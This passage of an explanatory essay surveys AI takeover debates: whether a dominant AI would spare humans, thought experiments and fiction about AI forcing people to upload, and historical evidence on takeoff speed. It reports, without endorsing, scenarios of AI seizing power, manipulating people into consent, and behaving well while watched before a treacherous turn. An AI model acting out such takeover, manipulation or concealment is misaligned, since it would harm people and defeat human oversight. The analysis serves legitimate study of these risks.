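However, people whose things are taken resist, break machines and stop cooperating, and an AI that depends on human power stations and repair crews can tolerate little of that. If AI grew stronger gradually, compromise could work better than force for a long time, both with people and with rival AIs. The trade objection holds for as long as that is true, but it fails for an AI that can take what it wants with almost no effort or risk.

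Ownership looks like a firmer basis than work, because an owner doesn't have to be useful. People own the world's land, companies and data centres. If AI made the economy a thousand times larger and the human share of income fell to 1%, people would still have ten times as much as they have now. AIs that owned property might have reason to respect people's property rights, since if they helped strip one group of owners of those rights, they could be the next to lose theirs.

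But somebody has to enforce property rights. If AI systems ran the courts, the police and the land registers, human ownership would last only as long as those systems upheld it. Yudkowsky gives the example of the European colonisation of the Americas. He points out that comparative advantage did not guarantee that the colonists would gain more by trading peacefully than by taking the land, because the inhabitants' labour was not necessarily worth more to the colonists than the land was. Humans could also lose their property legally, through a long series of bad bargains with cleverer AI systems.

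Property rights that hold from the beginning might stop an AI from seizing power, so the objection applies mainly to the second step of the claim, whether any AI could seize power. An AI that had already taken over could ignore those rights.

### The price of leaving the Earth alone

Yudkowsky argued in 2024 that an AI able to take everything would not spare Earth just because Earth is a tiny part of what the solar system offers. Earth intercepts only about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. The same fraction of the $170 billion fortune of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, is about $77, and Arnault will not send you $77 merely because he can afford to. Similarly, an AI that left a gap in its Dyson sphere to let sunlight reach Earth would have slightly less energy for everything else, and it would have no reason to accept that loss unless it valued something on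 Earth.

This is a convincing answer to people who rely only on the size of the solar system. It leaves open whether an AI might care about people a little, which might be enough for it to spare them.

*What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly "nice"?* (2024) traces the dispute over whether AIs would be slightly nice back to Soares and Christiano. Christiano estimated that killing humanity would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth more resources. A trillionth of the world's present output is about $100 a year. He wrote that humanity would gladly pay far more than that for many things, including the preservation of nature and respect for gods that most people don't believe in. A mind that grew up among people and learned from them could easily pick up a weak preference in their favour, and that would be enough to outweigh such a small gain.

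Yudkowsky has a partial answer. If Arnault threw $77 at things picked at random, he would run out of money before he had paid for three billion of them, and there are far more than three billion things to pay for. A general readiness to spend small sums doesn't help people unless some of it goes to people in particular. He concedes that an AI with that preference could satisfy it very cheaply. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so all of humanity needs around 800 billion watts, about one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that falls on the Earth. (Growing the food in ordinary fields takes far more, because crops capture so little of the light.)

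In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt agrees with Soares that if misaligned AIs held all the power and had no motive of any kind to keep people alive, everyone would die, most likely as a by-product of industrial growth. But he thinks keeping people alive would delay that growth by probably less than a month and would use well under a billionth of the resources the AIs could eventually reach. Keeping them only as uploads might use nearer a trillionth. He puts the chance that the AIs would have at least a small motive to spare people at about 85%, and the chance that a small motive would fail to save them at about one in five. Together these give roughly a 70% chance that a small motive exists and is enough.

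He adds that an AI might also kill large numbers of people in order to win, or might want to do something to them that amounts to killing them. He expects about half of all living people to die if misaligned AIs take over, with a 25% chance of extinction. He describes the work as low-effort notes on a very speculative subject, and the numbers are his personal guesses, useful mainly for showing where a critic would have to disagree. One reader who shared many of his intuitions put the chance of the AI caring even a little at only 10–15%, which would bring that reader much closer to Soares's view.

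Greenblatt's reasons why a small motive might fail deserve more attention than his totals. One reason is impatience. An AI that values the far future as much as the present loses almost nothing by waiting a month. But if it values everything 1% less for each year it has to wait, which is very patient by human standards, a month's delay loses it about 0.08% of everything it hopes to gain, or 1 part in 1,200. That is several hundred thousand times the billionth that made kindness look like such a small sacrifice.

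Competition could give an AI even more reason not to spare people. If several AIs are racing for territory and each doubles its industry every month, one that pauses for a month to protect people ends up half the size of its rivals. Christiano thought this was the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover. Soares doubted that such races would last long, because he expected a single AI to gain a decisive lead quickly. If he is right, people would lose their influence sooner, but the winner could spare them without falling behind a rival. If several AIs were evenly matched, people would have more bargaining power at first, but each AI might later decide that sparing them would set it back too far.

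### Would a trained AI be so single-minded?

The paperclip maker has one unchanging goal and no competing motives. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Bostrom on Superintelligence* (2014) points out that Bostrom relies on such stable, overwhelming goals when he defends the orthogonality thesis, and that he claims only that a superintelligence could have them. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a blog post from Utrecht University, objects to the similar picture in Omohundro's work, in which any goal justifies any means.

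Developers train today's language models on human text and then adjust them by rewarding some answers over others. They don't write in a final goal, though the resulting models can pursue a task for hours. Such a system might have many partial and conflicting preferences, or nothing that should be called a preference.

Yudkowsky expects training for harder tasks to produce persistence whether or not anyone wants it. His comparison is with Stockfish, a chess program that fights for every pawn without any passion for chess. Fighting for pawns comes with searching for moves that win. A programmer could build a version that gives away a pawn or two when it is sure of winning, but it would be a more complicated program, not a simpler one. An AI that can cure cancer would similarly need to notice its errors, back up and try another way, and companies will keep training for this because it sells.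 (Researchers have seen some systems seek access that nobody gave them, as a later section describes.)

He also doubts that an easygoing AI would stay harmless. The easiest way for it to do a task may be to build a helper that isn't easygoing. And an AI with a hundred untidy goals would have reason to enclose the Sun for its energy if a little more energy could always advance just one of them.

The Stockfish example doesn't fully support Yudkowsky's argument. Stockfish is relentless inside a game, but it has never tried to acquire a second computer, because its search covers only what happens on the board. An AI could likewise persist at a task without seeking unlimited resources. The point about a hundred goals can also be used against his argument. Christiano thought preferences form in messy ways, and that most minds would therefore care a little, for good or ill, about the civilisation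 that made them. If an AI has enough stray goals for one of them to require the whole Sun, it may well have another that concerns people, and that one would take far fewer resources to satisfy.

The kind of concern an AI would have for people is harder to predict. A reply in *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly "nice"?* points out that human kindness ranges from the Buddha's to Stalin's, and that a model that can imitate any human mind could end up anywhere in that range. Soares thought it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something rather like humans, but this didn't reassure him. People who set out to protect nature might also decide to end the suffering of wild animals, and would greatly change the animals in the process. An AI that was fond of people might similarly improve them without asking, until they were no longer the same people.

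## Thought experiments about forced mind uploading

Forced uploading is a danger mainly from an AI that aims to get something from people or do something for them, and gives little weight to their wishes. Being used as raw material is a danger even from an AI with no such aims.

Robin Hanson's *If Uploads Come First* (1994) compares uploading to moving a program onto a new kind of computer. A programmer who knows the language can do this without understanding how the program works. In the same way, a machine might copy a brain, one small unit at a time, without any theory of how brains think. (A later section covers whether anyone could build such a machine.)

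### From an offer to a threat

The roboticist Hans Moravec (1986), in *Dualism Through Reductionism*, called uploading a real and "highly desirable" possibility, because people would otherwise fall behind superintelligent machines and miss everything interesting. *Pattern Identity*, an essay critical of uploading, takes its account of the surgery from his 1988 book *Mind Children*. Nobody forces the patient, who is awake during the surgery. The robot surgeon's hand branches into billions of microscopic fingers. According to *Uploading by the Moravec Procedure*, the fingers expose a layer of brain cells and record their activity, and a computer then builds a simulation that behaves the same way. The surgeon removes those cells and moves on to the next layer. In *Mind Children* the patient can also press a button to switch briefly to the simulation, and the surgeon continues only once the patient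 is satisfied with it.

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) imagined a "Sysop", a superintelligent AI that acts as an operating system for all the matter in the solar system. It does what people ask unless the request would violate someone else's rights. For example, it refuses when one person asks it to "upload and upgrade someone against their will".

By April 2002, people on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for enthusiasts of future technology, were arguing about an AI that would upload people by force on its own initiative. Yudkowsky wrote there that Michael Anissimov, another writer on the singularity, was the only person he knew of who had discussed the idea.

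The AI researcher Ben Goertzel also wrote about hard takeoff, but he is a weaker source for the warning. *Encouraging a Positive Transcension* (2004) attributes the prediction of a takeoff within hours or minutes to Yudkowsky, and takes its example of mass uploading from Damien Broderick's novel *Transcension*. In the novel, the AI that rules the Earth decides that maintaining human lives conflicts with its other goals, and uploads everyone to protect them more easily and help them develop. Goertzel doubted that an AI would seize everything for itself unless somebody programmed it to want power.

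### To save resources

Yudkowsky attributed to Anissimov the idea that an AI would save computing resources by moving people who refused uploading into a simulation of their old world without their noticing. Lee Corbin, in *Definitions of friendliness?* (2002), thought this would be considerate. He wrote that everyone would be better off uploaded, "whether they realize it or not". He argued that they would at least have the same life as before with no risk of its ending, and probably fewer red lights on the way to work.

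Yudkowsky (2002) replied that this would be "friendly but not Friendly", using the capital letter for an AI that met his standard. He put it in the same class as an AI that takes 99% of the universe for itself and runs the remaining 1% as a home for humans, whom it helps on request.

Corbin's AI is dangerous to anyone who wants to keep a body because it cares about human lives. Suppose, in invented units, that leaving a person on Earth takes 1,000 units of an AI's resources and running the same person as an upload takes 1. If the AI values the person's life at less than 1 unit, it lets the person die. Whether it values that life at 10 units or 10 million, uploading preserves it with fewer resources. The AI would leave the person alone only if it had a separate concern for what the person wants, worth at least 999 units.

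Greenblatt's rough estimates from the previous section imply a similar ratio between the resources the two options need. Even the option that needs more would use so little of an AI's eventual resources that a very slight respect for human wishes would be enough for the AI to choose it.

In another mailing-list thread, a contributor who signed as Charlie doubted that the shortage would come soon. He argued that if a human mind needs as little computing as Moravec estimated, there would be plenty of room until superintelligences had grown far beyond human size. He expected a gap, possibly of many years, between the first uploads and any competition that affected people who had not uploaded. This is a good reason to doubt that an AI would upload everyone on its first day in power. It is less reassuring about what would happen to people who refuse uploading once that competition began, which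 would be sooner if the economy doubled every few months.

### To satisfy a badly worded goal

Bostrom uses the term "perverse instantiation" for cases where an AI achieves its goal in a way its makers never intended. *Superintelligence 12*, another reading guide to his book, gives the example of people asking an AI to make them smile. The AI directly manipulates their facial muscles or brain chemistry instead of giving them a reason to smile.

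Later in the book, Bostrom extends his example of the sponsor with electrodes in his brain. An AI with the goal of making people happy could do better than brain surgery. It could upload them, give the uploads the digital equivalent of a drug, record one minute of ecstasy, and replay that minute over and over on fast computers. This would produce far more happiness than electrodes, as long as the uploads count as "us".

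An AI told to "keep humans safe and happy" could also end up uploading people by force. Uploading could make people safer, because bodies age, catch diseases and get injured in car crashes, whereas an AI can keep backup copies of an upload in several places. The AI could then edit the uploads to make them happier, and its goal gives it no reason to ask permission for either step.

Yudkowsky had found a related flaw in a subtler design, in which the AI must work out which goals would satisfy people most. Such an AI could instead alter people's brains until they were satisfied. He proposed making consent one of the AI's current goals and preventing the search for better goals from overriding it.

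One objection is that a superintelligence would know what its makers meant. Bostrom agrees that it might, but thinks it would care only if they had succeeded in making that its goal. The objection is stronger for today's language models, which usually take a request in its ordinary sense. An analysis published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies also points out that many mistakes in an AI's goals would be harmless in a weak system, but even a minor one could be disastrous in an AI that nobody can stop.

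### To learn something

An AI that hadn't yet secured its position might scan people to find passwords, military plans or the knowledge needed to run a power station. A more secure one might scan them to predict their behavior. Goertzel describes an "AI Big Brother", a guardian meant to keep humanity roughly as it is. It might scan brains worldwide in real time for murderous thoughts or ideas about building self-modifying AI.

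His guardian reads minds without replacing them. An AI that only wanted information would have no reason to keep an upload running once it had its answer, and little reason to scan everyone. Eight billion brains hold much of the same knowledge, and an AI could get much of the rest by watching people or asking them. A desire for information could explain scanning generals and engineers much better than scanning all of humanity.

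### To keep people for later

Samantha Atkins (2002) defended storing scans of people on the same mailing list. She compared humanity to a madman who will destroy himself and others and is too mad to agree to treatment. She argued that a compassionate superintelligence that saw people heading for mutual destruction might keep scans of everyone, current to within a fraction of a second, and revive them in different circumstances if disaster struck. Corbin thought it would be criminal not to do this. He asked whether anyone could leave castaways to die on a raft, or refuse to resurrect prehistoric humans if that became possible.

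However, the castaways presumably want to be rescued, so a closer comparison would be someone on a raft who waves the boat away. Atkins's madman is a better case for overriding a refusal, because people do sometimes treat patients who cannot decide for themselves. But in her scenario the AI makes the diagnosis, and if refusing the cure is a symptom, anyone who refuses counts as insane.

Atkins was answering Robert Bradbury, who objected that forced uploading would violate the Extropians' principle of self-direction. Bradbury said he had got out of one womb and was not about to climb back into another without a lot of thought. A backup that an AI never runs would intrude on him less than a forced move into a simulation, since he could go on living as before, but he would still have to trust the AI with a complete record of his mind.

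An AI might also store people as scans because it had not decided what to do with them. In one ending of the scenario *AI 2027*, AIs keep scanned brains for study or revival. A scan has no experiences unless it is run, so if the original person is dead, storage differs from death only if the AI later runs the scan.

### Three stories

Roger Williams wrote his novel *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect* in 1994 and published it online in 2002. Its AI, Prime Intellect, follows Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. The First Law forbids a robot to harm a human or to let one come to harm through inaction. The Second requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First. Prime Intellect discovers how to control matter directly and heals the sick. It then moves everyone, without asking for their consent, into a world that it runs, where nobody can permanently die. Its laws don't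 require consent, and the First Law overrides any order to let someone die. One of the main characters spends centuries seeking out violent deaths, and the AI reverses every one.

A programmer might respond by adding a rule that the AI may upload only people who agree. *Friendship is Optimal* (2012), by a writer using the name Iceman, is about an AI with such a rule. It runs an online game based on *My Little Pony*, and its goal is to satisfy human values through friendship and ponies. It studies each player closely enough to find an argument or a moment of loneliness that will get them to agree. As people leave, shops and public services fail, and life gets harder for those who stay. The AI eventually turns the Earth into more computing hardware. All of this complies with the rule, which doesn't limit how the AI gets people's agreement or what it does with the planet.

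In Charles Stross's *Accelerando* (2005), many artificial minds displace humanity, rather than a single AI following a flawed rule. In the first chapter, lobsters uploaded without their consent try to escape human control. Many people later upload by choice. Over several decades, minds descended from automated companies take over the economy and dismantle the inner planets for computing material, and humans retreat to the outer solar system. The new minds also simulate long-dead people from historical records. A rule requiring consent to brain scanning would have protected almost nobody in this story, because the new minds can destroy most people's world without scanning their brains.

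Stories like these can expose a gap in a rule. One consistent counterexample, even a fictional one like Williams's, refutes the claim that no AI could harm people while obeying the Three Laws. Iceman's story is a counterexample to the claim that requiring consent protects people.

The stories don't show how likely any of this is. Williams gave Prime Intellect a power over matter that no known physics supports, and Iceman gave his AI the ability to talk almost anyone into almost anything. Adding realistic detail makes a story more convincing even though it makes the story less probable. A plot that depends on ten developments, each with a 90% chance given those before it, has about a 35% chance of happening as written. A designer can use these stories to check a proposed rule, but the vividness of an outcome isn't evidence that it will happen.

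### Would the upload be the same person?

Corbin assumed that people would survive the move. The philosopher David Chalmers examined that assumption in 2010 by comparing several procedures. Destructive uploading takes the brain apart to scan it, so only the upload remains. Non-destructive uploading leaves the original person alive alongside the upload. Gradual uploading replaces the brain piece by piece with parts that do the same job. Moravec's surgery is gradual but also destroys the brain.

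Non-destructive uploading makes the upload look like a mere copy. Suppose Anna has her brain scanned while she sleeps and wakes up on the same table, and her upload wakes up in a computer. Anna is still Anna, and the two of them can have a conversation, so the upload must be somebody else. If the technician then killed Anna, the upload would not become her. In destructive uploading, she dies during the scan instead of just after it, and it's hard to see why a few minutes should determine whether she survives.

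Gradual uploading suggests that a person could survive being uploaded. Suppose a surgeon replaces 1% of Anna's brain each month while she keeps working and seeing her friends. No single operation seems to kill her, yet after 100 months none of the original tissue is left. If she has survived, her survival did not depend on that tissue. The surgeon could also replace it all in 100 minutes or 100 seconds, and anyone who thinks Anna would survive only the slow version has to explain why speed matters. Chalmers considered gradual uploading the safest way to survive and was much less sure that a person would survive destructive uploading.

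Some philosophers hold that a person is a living animal, in which case Anna dies no matter how slowly the surgeon works. Others agree with Parfit that strict identity matters less than whether someone carries on her memories, character and plans.

These views differ on whether forced uploading would kidnap people or kill them. If people are their bodies, an AI that destructively uploads everyone has caused human extinction and left replicas behind. Questioning the replicas would not reveal the mistake, because each would remember the original person's childhood and sincerely report having survived.

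It is also uncertain whether an upload would be conscious. Hanson defines an upload as matching the original brain's behaviour, and notes that some people will doubt that it would feel the same from the inside. An upload that felt nothing would still say that it felt fine. An AI that uploaded everyone by force would be risking all their lives on the assumption that uploads are conscious, without letting each person choose whether to take that risk.

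### When a yes counts as consent

*Souls in Silicon* (Pohl and Moravec, 1993) tells the story of an employee whose body is certain to die and who may qualify for a "mind transplant", the only alternative to death. The company evidently wants its worker back. Its head visits with gifts and predicts that the employee will return to the office in two weeks.

Even so, the employee could give valid consent. Patients agree to dangerous operations because they will die without them, and a surgeon who didn't cause the disease isn't coercing them by offering a cure. But an AI that blocked the sunlight and then invited people to upload would be making a threat, because it would have created the need for its own offer. Iceman's AI falls in between, since each upload is voluntary but the AI knows that each one will put more pressure on the people who remain.

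Manipulation also invalidates consent, even when everything the AI says is true. One test is whether the person would still agree after learning how and why the AI chose its words. People normally protect themselves by taking time and getting independent advice, but this helps little if the advisers also get their information from the AI. Destructive uploading also leaves no body to return to if the person later regrets the decision.

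How designers write consent into an AI's goals also matters. In Yudkowsky's Sysop, consent is a rule that the AI may not break. Goertzel preferred an AI that maximises choice, happiness and growth. He defined growth as an increase in the amount and complexity of patterns in the universe. When two beings' choices conflict, his AI favours the choice that would produce more happiness and growth overall. This is more flexible than a rule, but a villager who wants to keep a field could lose to a million uploads who want its matter for computers.

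Goertzel also considered a version in which choice comes first and the other two values only settle conflicts. This version protects the villager from an AI that merely thinks uploading would be good for him, but it does not protect him once the million uploads want his field, because the other two values would then settle the conflict.

### Life on someone else's computer

An upload depends completely on whoever controls the computer, who can pause it, copy it, change its memories or run it again from an earlier point. It has no body to escape with. *Malignant AI failure mode* defines Bostrom's term "mind crime" as the mistreatment of morally relevant computational processes. The term covers abuse of uploads and of any other program whose suffering matters, whether or not it started as a human brain. Bostrom imagined an AI that creates trillions of conscious simulated people to study human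 psychology, experiments on them, and deletes them when it has learned enough.

Copying and speed could make such abuse much worse than anything a human jailer can do. *Pattern Identity* quotes a passage in which Hanson imagines uploads living under an artificial sun that rises and sets 260 times a day. At that rate, a prisoner would live through about five years in an ordinary week. If the owner ran a thousand copies, they would together live through about five thousand years of imprisonment in that week.

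Yudkowsky considered the problem in 2001, using the computer-based communities, or "polises", of Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*. If defences beat attacks, each polis is safe from its neighbours, but nobody outside can stop a polis whose rulers torture trillions of victims. He thought a benevolent AI would therefore probably run a single Sysop underneath every community and block any attempt to create and abuse a mind.

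The Sysop solves the problem of the closed polis by placing everyone under one authority that nobody can overrule. Uploads could not escape this authority, though they would need to only if its goals contained a mistake. Yudkowsky left the choice between one Sysop and many independent civilisations to the AI because he thought the right choice depended on facts that people might not yet know.

### Uploading by choice

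None of this makes uploading bad in itself. An upload could live without disease or ageing and keep backups against accidents. Moravec wanted people to have the chance to think as well as the machines they had built. A dying person who accepts the argument that identity survives gradual replacement has a strong reason to try uploading.

Yudkowsky described how a good AI might offer uploading after a hard takeoff. Each of the six billion people then alive could upload and receive a six-billionth of the solar system, stay on Earth, or stay for a while to think about it. He suggested that those who stayed could fairly keep the Earth if their share of humanity was at least as large as the Earth's share of the solar system's mass, which is about three millionths. That would have required about 18,000 people.

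For the choice to be free, people also need a way to live if they refuse. Hanson predicts, in the abstract KurzweilAI published with his essay, that uploads would multiply quickly and wages would fall even as total wealth rose. A person with a body would then compete for work against copies that need no food or housing. That could drive people to upload even if no AI forced or deceived them.

Import AI (2025), a newsletter by Jack Clark, summarises a hopeful essay that assumes people have worked out how to give AI the right goals. In the essay, society taxes computing power and builds a very large welfare system before uploading becomes possible, and only then offers people the choice of merging with machines.

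## Historical analogies: evolution, economic growth and past inventions

Nobody has seen a machine go from human level to far beyond it, so people estimating how fast this could happen have looked for precedents, though they disagree about which ones apply. Human evolution gave one species power over all the others. Farming and industry also transformed the world, but each spread well beyond the people who started it. Many other inventions improved in small steps and gave nobody that kind of power.

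### Evolution against economic history

Yudkowsky and Hanson argued about these precedents in blog posts in late 2008, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute collected as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Yudkowsky expected one AI to pull ahead of the rest of the world, as humans had pulled ahead of other animals. Hanson expected the gains from AI to spread, as those from farming and industry had.

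Yudkowsky's case depends on the small difference between human and chimpanzee brains. When he restated the point in 2021, he argued that natural selection adds only a few genes at a time and that it favoured early humans who could chip handaxes and outwit one another. The same kind of brain could also build nuclear plants. He concludes that a small change in design can open up many abilities at once, and he thinks AI developers could stumble on such a change too.

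Hanson tested the idea on an imaginary company called UberTool. It plans to make tools that help it make better tools, keep the main improvements to itself, and emerge only when its costs are low enough to take over most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working.

The closest real case Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that people use computers to build a rapidly improving set of computer tools. By 1968 Engelbart's team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Yet the team never became extraordinarily productive, even at improving its own tools, and Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that a few key insights are rarely enough, because most tools also need thousands of small ones, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

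Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's loop was too weak to count. He cared about "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. A mouse saves an engineer some time but doesn't change the engineer's brain, whereas an AI that improves its own design becomes a better designer. Hanson answered that he wasn't sure he understood recursivity and didn't see why early wins would help AIs more than they help human teams.

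They agreed more about what makes a winner's lead large. Hanson listed conditions that widen it, such as unequal resources, early wins that help produce later ones, and designs that depend on a few crucial choices. Leaked information, shared standards and trade between rivals narrow it. Yudkowsky accepted the list and added to it.

Hanson used these conditions to explain why the precedents differ. The form of life that now covers the Earth seems to have wiped out every other form, but farming and industry produced much less lopsided results, mainly because information leaked more easily. A farmer's neighbours can watch and plant the same seeds, whereas chimpanzees have no way to copy a human brain. If he is right, which precedent fits AI depends largely on how quickly rivals can copy an AI, which people can observe.

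Economic history is still only partly reassuring. Hanson himself wrote that farmers displaced hunters. Farming knowledge spread between groups, which kept any single band of farmers from ruling the world but didn't preserve the hunters' way of life.

### Hanson's growth eras

Hanson expected change to be fast because it had been fast before. In *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes* (Hanson, 1998), he divided two million years of world output into hunting, farming and industry, each with its own steady growth rate. Two million years ago there were about 10,000 human foragers. By 10,000 years ago there were about four million, so their number had doubled roughly every 230,000 years. *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, also by Hanson, puts the modern doubling time at about 15 years, some sixty times as fast as under farming, which implies a farming doubling time of about 900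 years.

If another era sped up growth by the same factor as industry did, output would double every three months. If it sped up growth by as much as the earlier change from hunting to farming did, output would double about every three weeks. Hanson's 1998 paper suggested a doubling time of days, though he called the evidence weak. *Testing My Growth Model* forecasts that at some point in the next century or so, the world will take less than five years to switch to an economy that doubles every month or faster. At one doubling a month, output would grow about 4,000-fold in a year.

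Two transitions are limited evidence for this conclusion, and the underlying data are poor. Hanson adjusted a series by the economist Brad De Long, who had joined modern output figures to older population estimates. A commenter on *Does economic history point toward a singularity?*, who had built a statistical model of long-run growth, thought the data were so bad that complex mathematics might offer no more insight than an ordinary argument.

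The same history can also look like one long acceleration with no separate eras. Christiano's *Hyperbolic growth*, which also uses De Long's estimates, lists how long each doubling of world output took from the year 0. The doublings up to 1975 took 1,000, 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15 years, but the next took 20 years, and the one after that was taking longer still. *Historical economic growth trends*, by the AI research group AI Impacts, similarly finds that a simple extrapolation points to enormous growth this century, but that growth over the last fifty years has fallen far short of the trend.

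Both men made very loose predictions. Hanson probably won't live long enough to see his forecast of "within a century or so" proved wrong, and a growth curve doesn't show which technology would change the rate of growth.

Yudkowsky's precedent is even harder to turn into a duration. In 2021 he pointed out that people took about 10,000 years, an instant by evolutionary standards, to go from being mediocre at improving their own thinking to being barely able to build AI. He translated this into a month for AI, or possibly an hour. The result depends on which period the 10,000 years is compared with. It is about a six-hundredth of the time since the ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated, and a six-hundredth of seventy years of AI research is six weeks. The same calculation with 500 million years of animal brains gives half a day.

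### Would a weaker version come first?

In his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano argued from the history of technology that a slightly worse version of most inventions is easier to build, so if many people are trying, somebody builds the worse version first. Because a slightly worse superintelligence would still be enormously useful, he expected a slow takeoff, with an economic boom before any sudden leap.

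Paul Christiano thought chimpanzees were a poor guide to AI progress because natural selection never favoured them for being able to do science or run factories. AI companies do select for usefulness, so they would build general ability into their products as soon as it helped. He also argued that if investors would pay for an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it would almost certainly have been worth spending half as much on one that could only transform the world. He still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three, according to Scott Alexander's summary of the dispute, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

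In September 2021 Yudkowsky went through the essay section by section and then argued with Christiano directly. He mainly objected that having nearly all of a technology doesn't bring nearly all of its effects. Chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's machinery, he said, but far less than 10% of humanity's impact. He knew of no company that had 95% of Amazon's ideas and a tenth of its value, and of no cryptocurrency from the year before Bitcoin that handled a tenth as many transactions.

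He compared self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction, in which each generation of neutrons produces the next. Two almost identical reactors could have very different results. After 10,000 generations, a reaction in which every 1,000 neutrons produce 999 more shrinks to about a 22,000th of its original size, while one in which they produce 1,001 grows about 22,000-fold.

Christiano answered that if one AI could improve itself to superintelligence in a day, an earlier one could have done it in a month and would have reached superintelligence first. He expected AI to overtake people at research when the two were about equally fast. At that point, AI's contribution would take something like a year to double.

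The reactor example fits this answer better than Yudkowsky acknowledged. Just above the threshold, when every 1,000 neutrons produce 1,001, the number of neutrons takes about 700 generations to double. That is quick in a reactor because a generation lasts a tiny fraction of a second, but a generation of AI models has so far taken months. So AI could cross a threshold without taking off in days, unless it could improve itself without waiting for a new model.

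Yudkowsky also doubted that useful AI would show up in economic statistics. He said researchers could already design a vaccine in a day and the remaining delay was bureaucratic, so an AI that designed one in an hour would change very little until a later AI was powerful enough to get around the bureaucracy. A slightly weaker AI would not necessarily give a warning either. Much as in Bostrom's treacherous turn, an AI that could hide only 95% of its actions would do nothing suspicious, because it would expect to be caught.

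His last objection was that investors might overlook the important approach. The Wright brothers accounted for a tiny share of spending on travelling machines. AlphaGo, the program from the AI company DeepMind that beat a leading Go champion in 2016, came from a small team with access to Google's specialised chips, and no comparable team was trying to build the same thing. Christiano replied that AlphaGo's jump happened because a large laboratory had entered a field previously left to individual programmers, and that even then it amounted to a few years of progress. He thought such opportunities would be rare in an industry already spending hundreds of billions of dollars.

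### How often technologies jump

Either side can easily pick examples like Amazon and AlphaGo to suit its case. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) looked at more cases and used one method for all of them. The researchers collected inventions that they or others suspected of causing a jump, found data on a related measure of progress, and extrapolated the earlier trend. They expressed the size of each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. For example, suppose a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. If it is now at 800, it has made 100 years of progress in five, so the jump is 95 years.

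| Development | Measure | Size of jump |
|---|---|---|
| First nuclear weapons | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 years |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a message across the Atlantic | 2,085 years |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | 351 years |
| A new superconductor, 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 years |
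| Eli Whitney's cotton gin, 1793 | Cotton ginned per person per day | 10 to 25 years |
| Penicillin | Deaths from syphilis in the United States | None over 10 years |
| Chess programs, 1984 to 2018 | Rating of the best program | None over 10 years |
| AlexNet, an image-recognition program, 2012 | Share of images labelled wrongly | None over 10 years |

Of the 38 trends, 20 contained at least one jump of more than ten years and 15 contained one of more than a century. The researchers applied a stricter test for clear breaks, since a jump means little if the earlier trend was uncertain. Ten events passed that test with jumps of more than a century, and they affected 12 of the trends (32%).

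AI Impacts treats this as a loose upper limit, because it chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps. *A prior for technological discontinuities* separately counted big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies. It assumes that a third of these would survive closer study, leaving 4 in 50, or 8%. That is the chance of a jump at some point in a technology's history. The chance that AI would jump around human level in particular should be lower, unless there is something special about that point.

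Jumps were also much more common in single features of a product, such as the height of buildings, than in measures of how well it did its job, appearing in 13 of 16 trends for features but only 2 of 6 for performance. Nuclear weapons jumped thousands of years ahead of the earlier trend in energy per kilogram but made no clear jump in explosive power per dollar. This favours Christiano, who was talking about economic value. But governments wanted atomic bombs for their destructiveness rather than their price, and somebody trying to seize power might also care far more about a single ability than about its price.

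The 1919 flight supports Yudkowsky's point about thresholds. Aeroplanes were already faster than ships, but none could stay in the air long enough to cross the ocean without stopping. Their range improved until one could, and the record speed for crossing the Atlantic jumped. An AI's abilities might likewise improve steadily until it could do some crucial task from beginning to end, such as running a research programme alone.

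AI Impacts said in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* that it had seen no convincing reason to think a large jump in progress is more likely in AI than in technology generally, where such jumps are very rare, though it considered the question open. That base rate is a reasonable starting point for someone who knows nothing else about AI, but it cannot settle whether AI has a threshold at which such a jump would occur. Physicists had good reason to expect an enormous explosion from uranium because of experiments on uranium itself rather than the history of earlier explosives.

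### Losing control gradually, then quickly

People could lose control without a sudden jump, as the capability–control gap illustrated. In *Will AI see sudden progress?* (Grace, 2018), Katja Grace of AI Impacts thought a small group or an AI could take over the world without a sudden step in technology, though she considered it less likely.

Christiano described two ways this could happen in his 2019 post *What failure looks like*. In one, AI becomes very good at achieving whatever people can measure. A police force uses it to reduce reported crime, and a company uses it to raise its profits on paper. These goals start out close to what people want, but reported crime also falls when victims stop reporting it. People notice and correct some of the problems, but they rely on other measures that AI can also learn to satisfy. The real decisions gradually move to systems that people can no longer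 follow, without a clear turning point.

The other scenario ends abruptly. Systems that seek influence behave well while people are watching, as in a treacherous turn, and spread through companies, armies and public services for years. Then a war, a cyber attack or a natural disaster makes some of them fail, and the disruption pushes others into unfamiliar conditions, where they fail too. By then people may depend on the systems too heavily to switch them off. Christiano called this a "correlated automation failure".

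Power grids already fail in a somewhat similar way. In August 2003, faults that began in Ohio cut off electricity to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, most of them within minutes. Engineers restored most of the power within days because the equipment still responded to their commands, which it would not do in Christiano's case.

This weakens the link between a hard takeoff and loss of control. Capabilities could rise smoothly for years, with no single AI far ahead of the others, and people could still lose control in a week. The argument is hypothetical, and it assumes that many influence-seeking systems would go undetected for a long time.

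### The predictions against events up to 2026

Hanson has been right about rivalry so far. No UberTool has appeared, and several American and Chinese companies build advanced AI. Open models trail the best closed ones by only a few months, and methods have spread through published papers, departing employees and the models themselves.

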